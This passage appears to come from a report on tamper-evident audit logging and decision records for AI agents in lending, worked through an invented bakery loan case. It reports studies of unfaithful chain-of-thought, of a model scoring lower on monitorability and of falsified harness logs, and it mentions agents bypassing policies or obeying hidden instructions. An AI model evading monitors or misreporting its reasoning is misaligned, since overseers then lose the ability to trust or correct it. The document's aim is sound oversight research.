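The tool call recorded in the log should be the command that actually ran. An agent may propose one action and the surrounding software may block or alter it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the proposal and the executed command in separate fields. The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. Anyone who saw only the final email could not tell whether the agent had bypassed the policy.

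The output field should record what changed, which may differ from the agent's account of it. Here the change removed the notice from the summary the credit officer was about to read, which matters a good deal to her if someone later asks why she approved the loan.

The authority field is easy to fill in badly. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, invents a firm that claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission on record for that email. Zhao counts this as a breach of the firm's policy because the only sign of approval came from the agent's own interface. Entry 3466 therefore cites the agent register, which the agent cannot edit. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions, goes a little further by tying each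 decision to the exact permission and version it relied on.

### Following a task from agent to agent

Both entries by the document-sorting agent list entry 3412 as their parent. The parent of entry 3412 is entry 3390, in which the case agent opened the bakery's application. An investigator can trace the discarded notice back to the application, checking at each step which agent asked for the work and what it asked for.

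An audit trail can easily lose the chain of delegation behind an action. Nian and colleagues describe one agent that delegates a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's request for the data, it identifies the agent that acted last but not the one that delegated the task.

Each link should also show how much authority passed along it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system built for agents on personal computers, in which only people can create agents and an agent can pass on only part of its own permissions. An investigator can then check the links one at a time. If the document-sorting agent had deleted the notice, the fault would be clear, because the agent's register entry does not permit it to delete anything.

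Delegation between companies is harder to trace because each company holds only half the chain of records. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the receiving agent's log entry include a reference to the exact entry in the requesting agent's log and a signed token stating the scope of the request. The credit bureau would have to agree to produce such tokens.

A dedicated field for the parent also makes searching easier. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues wanted to know whether one agent had delegated a destructive action to another. A text search for "delegation" returned 13 events, only one of which was relevant. A search that followed the parent field returned just that event. The researchers planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, so a practised investigator with ordinary logs might do better than their text search.

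Parent links alone would not explain the bakery's loan. They lead from the notice up to the application, but not to the software-writing agent, which was working on a different job two weeks earlier. An investigator can find that agent only through the version number of the matching rule, so the rule's change log has to use the same version numbers. Zhao leaves to future work the question of who is responsible when agents delegate to one another in a chain.

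### Why running the agent again may not settle it

If a lender gives the bakery's file to the agent again, the result may differ even if nobody has changed anything. A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and the software picks one partly at random. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

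The lender can usually turn off the randomness so that the software always picks the most likely continuation, but small differences between runs can remain. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can affect how the arithmetic is rounded. Occasionally this changes which of two almost equally likely continuations the software picks.

Suppliers also update models, sometimes under the same name, and withdraw old ones. By the time the bakery defaults, the January release may no longer exist. The data may have changed too. If the bakery has since paid its tax, the state database might return no notice for the agent to set aside.

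Rerunning the agent can still show how consistently it handles such notices, though not what happened on 12 March. If the lender ran the stored file a hundred times and the agent discarded the notice in thirty of them, the lender would learn that its handling is erratic. The name comparison is more dependable because it is ordinary software, so version 7 should return 0.88 again for the same two names.

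The software therefore has to store these things when the agent acts:

- the exact text that the model received, including its instructions
- the exact text that it returned, including any tool calls that the software refused
- copies of the documents as they stood, since a link will lead to the current version
- the model's name, release and settings
- the versions of the rules and tools in use, with the old versions still available.

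Some designs log only a fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes if the document does. This saves space, but Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that if the lender loses the document, the fingerprint proves only that something once existed.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Stored records are weak evidence if somebody can edit them without being noticed. The usual protection is a hash function, which computes a file's fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Changing a single comma gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

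In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is entry number i, `H` is the hash function, and `||` means joining the two pieces end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026), another design for recording agents' runs, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

If a manager edits entry 3466 after the default to make it look as if the notice stayed in the officer's summary, the entry no longer matches its hash. If the manager replaces that hash, the hash of entry 3467 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. A manager who controls the whole log can recompute every hash in seconds, so somebody else must hold a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, lets an operator save the latest hash in outside storage that accepts additions but not changes.

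Checking a single entry against a chain is slow because the auditor needs every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, remains.

With eight entries, proving that `e_3` is in the tree takes three hashes: the hash of `e_4`, the combined hash of `e_1` and `e_2`, and the combined hash of `e_5` to `e_8`. The auditor hashes `e_3`, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result equals the root.

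Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, a proof for one of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The lender would write a million entries in roughly nine weeks. Zhang measured proofs of 14 hashes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is consistent with this growth. The lender could use such a proof to confirm one entry about the bakery without showing anyone another borrower's file.

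Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by making ten edits to a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed nine, missing only the edit to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. The Merkle tree exposed all ten. Neither could expose a lender that kept two internally consistent logs and showed them to different people. Comparing the logs with roots stored externally detected this every time.

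If an outsider has held the root since March, a valid proof shows that nobody has altered the entry since then. It does not show that the entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything the agents did.

### A second record outside the agent's reach

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the software that calls tools on a model's behalf and usually writes the log as well. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

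Software that nobody has tampered with can also leave gaps in the record. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time, as its makers released it. When a model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls that the model had made, and all 19 looked complete.

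Zhao proves that hashes and signatures cannot fill such gaps. Suppose the lender claims that a credit officer saw every tax notice the agents set aside in March. Perhaps the agents set aside three notices and officers saw all three. Or perhaps the agents also set aside a fourth, which no officer saw and the agents' log omits. The log is the same in both cases, even if its three entries are chained with hashes and signed, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot safely call the claim supported. Disproving the claim is easier, because one notice that demonstrably never reached an officer is enough.

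The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor the people who run it write. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model, and compared it with the harness's record to find omissions (items only in the ledger) and fabrications (items only in the record). In one set of tests, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

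Careful reading was no substitute. In a separate test on 115 altered records, twenty people read the copies, with three people reading each one. Their majority verdicts caught only 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean records.

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The lender would have to arrange such a record itself. The state tax database and the credit bureau probably log each request they receive. The model's supplier may also keep copies of the exchanges with the model. One supplier did so in Dai and colleagues' tests, and its copies matched the ledger exactly.

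Marking a notice as irrelevant is harder to check because it happens entirely inside the lender, where no outsider sees it. The lender could route the command through a document store that another department runs and have the store log it separately.

The second log only helps if the agents cannot write to it. An agent with broad access to a computer might delete a log to free space, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document it reads. Each agent also needs its own account. Zhao describes a mail system that shows four sent emails when the agent's log has only three. Nobody can tell who sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

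Zhao's argument assumes that the second writer keeps an accurate record and that the people who run the agent cannot alter it. These assumptions may fail if the agent and the second writer belong to departments that report to the same chief executive, especially after a large loss. An outside record keeper is safer for the few actions that could lead to a serious dispute.

Some of the 2026 designs are meant to do more. *Mandato* offers auditors a way to check that the record is complete without trusting the operator, but the check can cover only calls that pass through its checkpoint. Zhang claims that the system records every permitted action, yet the program accepts the agent's own report of what it executed. It also leaves refused actions out of the permanent log by default, though a lender would want to know about a refused attempt to open another customer's file.

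### Draft standards and measured costs

There is no settled standard yet for what an agent's log must contain. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. These duties start in December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, but Zhao could not obtain the text to assess it.

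A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is more specific. It requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven minimum fields. According to Zhao, these fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only the minimum could show that the document-sorting agent had marked a record as irrelevant, but not which record.

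An international meeting of scientists, companies and officials in Singapore in May 2026 led to a broader principle of auditability, which is that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during its work and afterwards. Under it, developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and companies that deploy agents should protect the logs and set alerts on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep the trail coherent.

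Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because, they argue, its form varies between models, it raises privacy problems and some suppliers' contracts may forbid keeping it. The Singapore principle seems to suit a lender better, because a lender will have to explain its decisions, though the logged reasoning may not be true.

Measured delays are small. Applied to the lender's 22,000 entries a day, the published medians look like this:

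| Design | What the timing covers | Median per entry | Lender's daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Writing and hashing an entry | 0.048 milliseconds | About 1 second |
| Zhang | Checking permission, recording the action and updating the tree | Up to 1.3 milliseconds | About 29 seconds |
| Nian and colleagues | Checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record | 8.3 milliseconds | About 3 minutes |

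The three systems do different amounts of work, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly synthetic events on one computer, where plain logging took 0.020 milliseconds. Zhang's prototype reloads all the earlier hashes each time it adds an entry, so Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000 entries, a number the lender would pass in its first week.

Storage costs little. At the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a year of entries would fill about 2.8 gigabytes. Copies of the documents, at 10 megabytes per application, would add a terabyte a year.

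The cost of publishing roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, depends heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that publishing one root for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The lender would pay about $127 a year on the first and about $379,000 on the second. It probably needs neither, because the researchers consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and the lender and the credit bureau could name a neutral keeper in their contract.

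### Privacy and unread logs

A log this detailed collects bank statements, tax debts and home addresses in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find them. A right to have personal data erased also conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. The usual compromise is to encrypt the sensitive content and chain only hashes of it. *aiAuthZ* wipes the encrypted content when the retention period ends and records the deletion as a new entry. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

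Hashing a nine-digit tax number on its own hides very little, because a computer can try all billion possibilities quickly, so the software has to mix in a secret random value. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry under its own key, which lets an operator show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. But the software can regenerate those keys from a master key for the whole batch, so erasure works only if the operator destroys the master key as well. The researchers do not claim that this satisfies European privacy law. Erasure would also leave the lender unable to read the notice it is trying to explain, so the lender has to consider that when choosing how long to keep the content, within whatever period the law sets.

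Hardly anyone will read the log, because at ten seconds an entry, one day's 22,000 entries would take 61 hours, a full day's work for nearly eight people. Software can do the routine work, such as comparing the agents' log with the document store every night and reporting any mismatch to the workflow's owner. People can then read the few files where something looks wrong, along with a random sample.

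Zhao suggests deciding what to check before opening the log. The lender would write down a precise claim, the period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each record. It might claim, for example, that an officer saw every tax notice with a name score above 0.85 that the agents set aside in March. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are too incomplete to settle it.

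Nian and colleagues show that leaving out a single required field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If its entries omitted the similarity score, the lender could keep 5.5 million of them a year and still not know how many notices the February edit had hidden.

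## Recording the reasons for a decision

The lender's log shows that the tax notice was removed from the bakery's file because its name score was too low for the matching rule. The log has no similar entry for the loan approval, because no single rule decided it. Someone who asks for "the reason" the lender approved the loan could want any of three things.

| Sense | How it reads for the bakery's loan | How to check it |
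|---|---|---|
| Cause of the output | "The agent recommended approval because the file it read had good accounts and no tax notice." | Change one fact and run the agent again |
| Justification | "Sales have risen for three years and cash covers six months' costs, so the loan meets our policy." | Compare it with the documents and the policy |
| A person's reason for adopting it | "I approved it because the accounts looked sound and the summary listed nothing against the bakery." | Read what the officer wrote at the time, or ask her |

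The cause of a decision may not justify it. If the agent tends to favour applications with long covering letters, the length of the bakery's letter may be part of the cause, though nobody would offer it as a justification. A justification can also be sound even if it played no part in the decision. The officer's own reason might be neither of these. She might have approved the loan because the agent is usually right and she had 7.2 minutes to decide.

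An engineer repairing the system needs the cause. An examiner checking whether the loan was within policy needs the justification, and the officer's manager needs to know what the officer was thinking. A form with one box marked "Reason" will usually collect a justification, since that is the easiest of the three to write.

### How engineers write reasons down

Software and design teams have tried for half a century to record why they chose one design over another. Werner Kunz and the planning theorist Horst Rittel proposed an early method in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). People write each issue as a question, list the positions that would answer it, and attach arguments for and against each position. For the lender, the issue might be "What score should the matching rule require?" One position is 0.85. An argument for it is that it catches more real debts, and an argument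 against it is that it attaches strangers' debts to applicants.

Kunz and Rittel's method follows a discussion as it unfolds, so the same consideration can come up under one position and never under another. Allan MacLean and colleagues dealt with that in *Questions, Options, and Criteria* (1991), which judges every option by the same criteria. The matching rule would look like this:

| Option | Misses few real debts | Adds few strangers' debts | No extra work for officers |
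|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.85 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raise to 0.92 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raise to 0.92, and have officers check scores from 0.85 to 0.92 | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the last option, a person would have seen the bakery's notice. Nobody at the lender appears to have considered this option, and a blank table would have made the omission hard to miss.

Michael Nygard, a software developer, argued for short records of architecture decisions in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each record is a text file of one or two pages with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. Teams number the files and keep them with the code. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

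Nygard worried that somebody who joins a project without knowing the reasons for an old decision can only blindly accept or change it. The software-writing agent that raised the threshold was in much the same position. Unless a file explained why the lender had chosen 0.85, the agent could not learn what the lower threshold was meant to protect.

Olaf Zimmermann, a software architect, wrote an even shorter template after managers asked him to fit each decision on one slide. The template in ozimmer.ch's *Architectural Decisions* (2020) is a single long sentence with slots for the options not chosen and the drawbacks. The lender's version, which somebody with authority would still have to sign, might read: "In the context of matching public records to applicants, facing complaints about strangers' debts, we decided for a score of 0.92 and neglected 0.85 and manual checks, to achieve fewer false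 matches, accepting that we will miss some debts that applicants really owe."

These methods come from software, but *Architecture Decision Record*, a short guide on Martin Fowler's website, suggests that brief decision records are worth considering in other kinds of work. Such records suit the lender's rules and policies best, because writing a one-page record for each of 400 applications a day would take much more work.

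### Why people stop writing them

The main obstacle has been that the person who writes the record seldom benefits from it. Jonathan Grudin described this mismatch for office software in *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988). A shared calendar helps the manager who calls meetings, but it only works if everyone else keeps their own calendar up to date. Design records have the same problem, because an engineer spends an hour writing something that helps a stranger three years later.

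Zimmermann found in practice that full records shared between projects took a great deal of effort to maintain, and warns that a log with more than 100 entries will probably bore its readers. Van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard (2011), in *A documentation framework for architecture decisions*, also call detailed descriptions resource-intensive. They tried their framework on a German security project with four developers. The team described its major decisions in detail and spent less effort on minor ones, which seems sensible. The developers chose not to record who was involved in each decision because they expected to remember, but the investigators at Renton found that such memory is not always reliable.

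Van Heesch and colleagues suggest that architects might avoid recording who made a decision because they fear being held accountable.

An AI agent can draft a record in seconds, but reading it still takes time. Using an agent also raises a new doubt about whether the record describes what happened.

That doubt is older than AI. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), Parnas and Clements argued that no software project has ever proceeded rationally from requirements to finished program. People change their minds, discover facts late and carry over favourite ideas. Parnas and Clements recommended writing the documents that a rational process would have produced, just as mathematicians publish a polished proof and not the muddle that led to it. Readers want to understand the program, not relive its discovery. But they also insisted on recording each alternative that the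 designers considered and rejected, with the reason for rejecting it.

This is good advice for a maintenance manual, but an account written that way is a justification and would mislead an investigator who read it as a history. Parnas and Clements even recommend that, when a design changes, the team rewrite the affected documents as if the new design had been the original one. The drug industry's rules forbid edits that obscure earlier entries. The lender can satisfy both by keeping a tidy explanation of the current matching rule and a separate dated log of how the rule came to be, whose entries nobody revises.

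### Whether a model's reasoning shows what moved it

Many current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems suitable to record as the cause of a decision. Researchers have tested whether it reports the actual cause by introducing a known cause and checking whether the model mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models toward particular answers and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the bias. In one test, they gave the model worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. In tests of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks, these biases cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

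Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more candid.

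Those models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in its reasoning for 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so for 89.9%, the highest. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hints more often.

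The percentages depend heavily on the marking method. One AI judge put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a combination of keyword rules and three other AI judges put it at 82.6%. For the professor hint alone, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3% on the same transcripts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, different marking and possibly an updated model. Quoting any of these figures as a model's definitive honesty rate would be unwise.

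A rougher keyword count found that the models' working mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the answers shown to users mentioned it only about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap matters more to the lender, because storing only the finished explanation will often mean discarding the better evidence. Some suppliers release only a summary of the working, in which case the lender can't store the full version.

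The newest evidence is OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra. It reports that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect what the model is doing. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the fall "a substantial decrease".

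OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Nobody is likely to instruct a loan agent to deceive its auditors, so the result doesn't mean that the reasoning recorded in a bakery's file is false. But a lender that upgrades to a newer model shouldn't assume that the stored reasoning has improved too.

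The AI's written reasoning is still worth keeping because, if it mentions the tax notice, the investigator knows where to look first. She learns very little if the notice isn't mentioned, since it could have influenced the answer anyway.

### Reasons from a conventional credit score

Many lenders use a statistical score instead of a language model, or alongside one. In the simplest kind, each fact about the applicant adds or removes points, so anyone can see which facts lowered the score the most. More accurate models combine facts in ways that aren't simple sums. Lenders use feature attribution to divide these models' scores among the inputs, partly because US law requires them to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

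SHAP is one popular method. It takes its name and its arithmetic from the Shapley value, a way of sharing out a joint result. Suppose an invented florist uses nearly all of her card limit and has a short credit history. The pass mark is 620, and the model gives these scores:

| | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 700 | 680 |
| High card use | 640 | 580 |

The florist scores 580. Compare her with a reference applicant who scores 700. If we change the reference applicant's card use first, the score falls by 60, and changing the history then takes off another 60. If we change the history first, the score falls by 20, and card use then takes off 100. The method averages over the two orders:

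`card use: (60 + 100) / 2 = 80`

`history: (60 + 20) / 2 = 40`

The parts add up to the full gap of 120, and card use comes out as the main reason, but this result depends on which reference applicant the lender chose. Suppose the lender instead compares the florist with someone who has high card use and a long history, and who also passes with 640. The florist differs from that applicant only in her history, so history gets all 60 points and card use gets none. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that an exact sum does not show that the reference was appropriate. A large share for a group of related inputs also does not settle which of them to name. "Revolving credit" could mean a high balance or a low limit, and the florist would need to respond differently to each.

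Another method, LIME, scores many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple formula to the results. It describes how small changes to the florist's application affect her score, whereas SHAP describes how she differs from a reference, so the two don't always agree. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied both to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them rather differently. SHAP ranked LIME's top input eleventh.

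Preparing the data differently can also change the amounts SHAP assigns to inputs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped one numerical input into bands, as a lender might do with income, without changing the model. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, SHAP's figures changed a lot while the prediction stayed the same. The inputs' order of importance barely changed, so the problem matters less for a lender that reports only the top few reasons.

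An attribution can also describe the model accurately but mislead readers about the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a past default ranked sixteenth out of seventeen inputs, probably because another input, the lender's internal grade, already took past defaults into account. A letter based on the ranking would give the grade as the reason without mentioning the default behind it.

Pratama and Tseng then did what several vendors propose and had a small language model turn the figures into prose. They audited one case, a person with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000. The text listed the applicant's age, income and business purpose as raising the risk, although the attributions had scored all three as *lowering* it. It left out the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. One case isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and a current model would probably do better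 than this one, which had 2.7 billion parameters. But software could have caught the errors with three checks: whether each factor named was among those supplied, whether its direction was right, and whether the text named the largest factor. Any lender that lets AI write such text could run these checks on every letter and use a fixed template when one fails.

### Taking the reason away and running the case again

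A counterfactual test involves changing the input so that the stated reason is no longer true, then checking whether the output changes. The test treats the explanation as a prediction of how the output will change, so it works on any model, including one whose internals the lender can't see.

Suppose the agent's draft for the bakery reads, "Approve. Sales have risen in each of the past three years." The lender has the stored file and can still use the January release of the model. An investigator would proceed as follows:

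1. Run the stored file many times and count how often the agent recommends approval, because a single run could be a fluke.
2. Edit the file so that sales are flat, change nothing else, and run it as many times again. The edit has to reach every document, or the agent will see accounts that contradict the bank statements.
3. Make a change of similar size that ought not to matter, such as a new telephone number, to find out whether any edit at all disturbs the result.
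4. Compare the shares.

These results are invented, with 200 runs for each version:

| Version of the file | Runs recommending approval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 194 | 97% |
| New telephone number | 193 | 96.5% |
| Flat sales | 190 | 95% |
| Cash covers one month's costs instead of six | 188 | 94% |
| Flat sales and little cash | 36 | 18% |
| As stored, with the tax notice put back | 22 | 11% |

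The approval rate was two percentage points lower with flat sales. With 200 runs for each version, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so it could easily be chance. An investigator who stopped there would report that rising sales had no effect on the recommendation.

That would be wrong, because rising sales and a healthy cash reserve were each enough on their own, so removing just one didn't change the decision. Only the version without both shows that they mattered. The bottom row shows that the absence of the tax notice was also a cause of the recommendation. The agent could hardly have mentioned this, since it had no information about what was missing. An investigator can find such a cause only by thinking to test for it.

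Testing every combination of reasons soon becomes impractical. Four possible reasons give 16 versions of the file, which take 3,200 runs at 200 runs per version. Ten reasons give 1,024 versions, which take more than 200,000 runs. The lender would have to choose a few combinations to test, and a record of what the agent read is the best guide for choosing them.

The same problem in a refusal hurts the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact makes it ineligible. An AI model truthfully explained that the assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

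A minimal set of facts is one that is enough for a refusal, but would not be if any fact were removed. Changing the facts named in an explanation can reverse the decision only if the explanation names at least one fact from every minimal set. The family's sets are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation has to name both. If the sets had a fact in common, naming that fact alone would be enough.

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on rules for benefits and for access to computer systems. In cases where several reasons could apply, the share of explanations that gave the applicant a way to succeed ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. Of 17,859 explanations that covered one true reason in full, 37% were ones where following the explanation would still have led to a refusal. When AI judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly all the explanations.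 A strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, and lenders could put that question to their own reviewers. The study's rules were explicit enough to compute every answer exactly, which a lender can't do for an agent that weighs a file as a whole.

People can easily misread a suggested change, even a workable one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that she would get a loan if her account balance were $14,000. She will try to plan around this, perhaps assuming that $15,000 would also be enough, but with a complex model that assumption may be wrong.

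Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran a counterfactual test on a task that resembles sorting records. Small open models chose among several candidates and generated explanations that one was rejected because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again, and as a control added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

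In one group of three models, adding the missing fact alone changed the choice about 3.6 times as often as adding the irrelevant sentence alone. A second group showed no reliable difference. The most robust finding was that the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it went into the profile the model had criticised than when it went elsewhere. Without a control, an investigator could mistake that effect for proof that the stated reason was real.

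Rastogi also found that in about 32% of specific rejections, the profile already contained the information the model described as missing. So the investigator should first check the stated reason against the file, which takes one reading and might save her 600 runs.

### Reasons drafted by AI, written by people, or fixed beforehand

An AI-drafted rationale is most reliable as a justification. It can cite every document and policy clause it depends on, and a person or another program can check the citations. Given the experimental results, it is weak evidence of what caused the decision, and it is no evidence of what the officer thought. The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) warns that a credit memo may carry little weight with an examiner, or with staff trying to recover a bad loan, if it reads like a machine's summary that lists every fact without judging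 its importance. These readers will want to know where human judgement came in.

A rationale written by a person isn't a reliable account of causes either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that its position had mattered. The officer may be just as mistaken about why the bakery appealed to her. Her own words do establish the grounds on which she was willing to approve the loan, and someone can hold her to them. If she edits the agent's draft, the lender should keep both versions, since the difference between them may be the only evidence of her judgement. If she signs it unchanged, the file shows that she adopted the text but may not show that she read it.

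Recording reasons before the outcome is known also prevents anyone from fitting them to the result. Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people who learn how an event turned out judge that outcome more predictable than people who don't. After the default, people at the lender will be inclined to remember having doubts about the bakery. A dated note, protected by the hashes in the audit trail, records what the officer expected in March.

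The lender can also set its criteria before it opens any file. A policy might state that an applicant who owes more than $10,000 in tax needs a second officer's approval. Auditors can then use the policy to judge whether the lender treated the bakery as it treated other applicants. The bakery owed $18,400, but the policy would not have helped with this loan, because the summary omitted the notice and the file would have appeared to comply.

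The officer's own view, before the agent's draft influences it, is the hardest thing to record. She could write it in one sentence before she opens the draft. At a minute a file, each of the six officers would spend more than an hour a day on this, so the lender might ask for it on one file in ten, chosen at random.

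## Recording evidence that was rejected

The officer's file on the bakery contains three years of rising sales, six months' cash and nothing that counts against the loan. The lender's agents might have searched thoroughly and found nothing bad, or they might have found something bad and left it out. The file would look the same in either case, so nobody can tell from it how careful the lender was. An auditor also needs to see any evidence the agents found against the loan, and why the lender approved the loan despite it.

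### The objection to launching Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and cold made them stiff. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the argument about the seals that had taken place the night before the launch.

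Thiokol's engineers learned that afternoon that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees, and gas had leaked past a seal on that flight. On a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

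Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching.

Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed a signed page. In it, the company acknowledged that the cold would slow the seals but did not mention that it had opposed the launch earlier that evening or that some of its engineers still did. When Marshall's director asked about the matter at 5 a.m., his staff described it as a concern that Thiokol and NASA had discussed and resolved. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

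The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. He may have been surer of that in hindsight, but the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of documents from the readiness reviews.

A written objection might have helped even the people on the phone. After a shorter call at 5:45 p.m., one Marshall manager understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions and decided not to tell the next level of management. At the end of the late call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already lost the argument with his own managers and felt he had done all he could.

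The managers also left out evidence without anyone hiding it. When they looked at whether cold damaged the seals, they compared only the flights that had damage. The Commission added the rest:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with seal damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Among the seven damaged flights alone, temperature seems to make little difference, because four were cold and three were warm. When the undamaged flights are included, the damage rate is 100% in the cold and 15% in the warm. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That slightly overstates the case, since the line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the data. The 17 undamaged flights were easy to dismiss as irrelevant, but the pattern is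 visible only when they are included.

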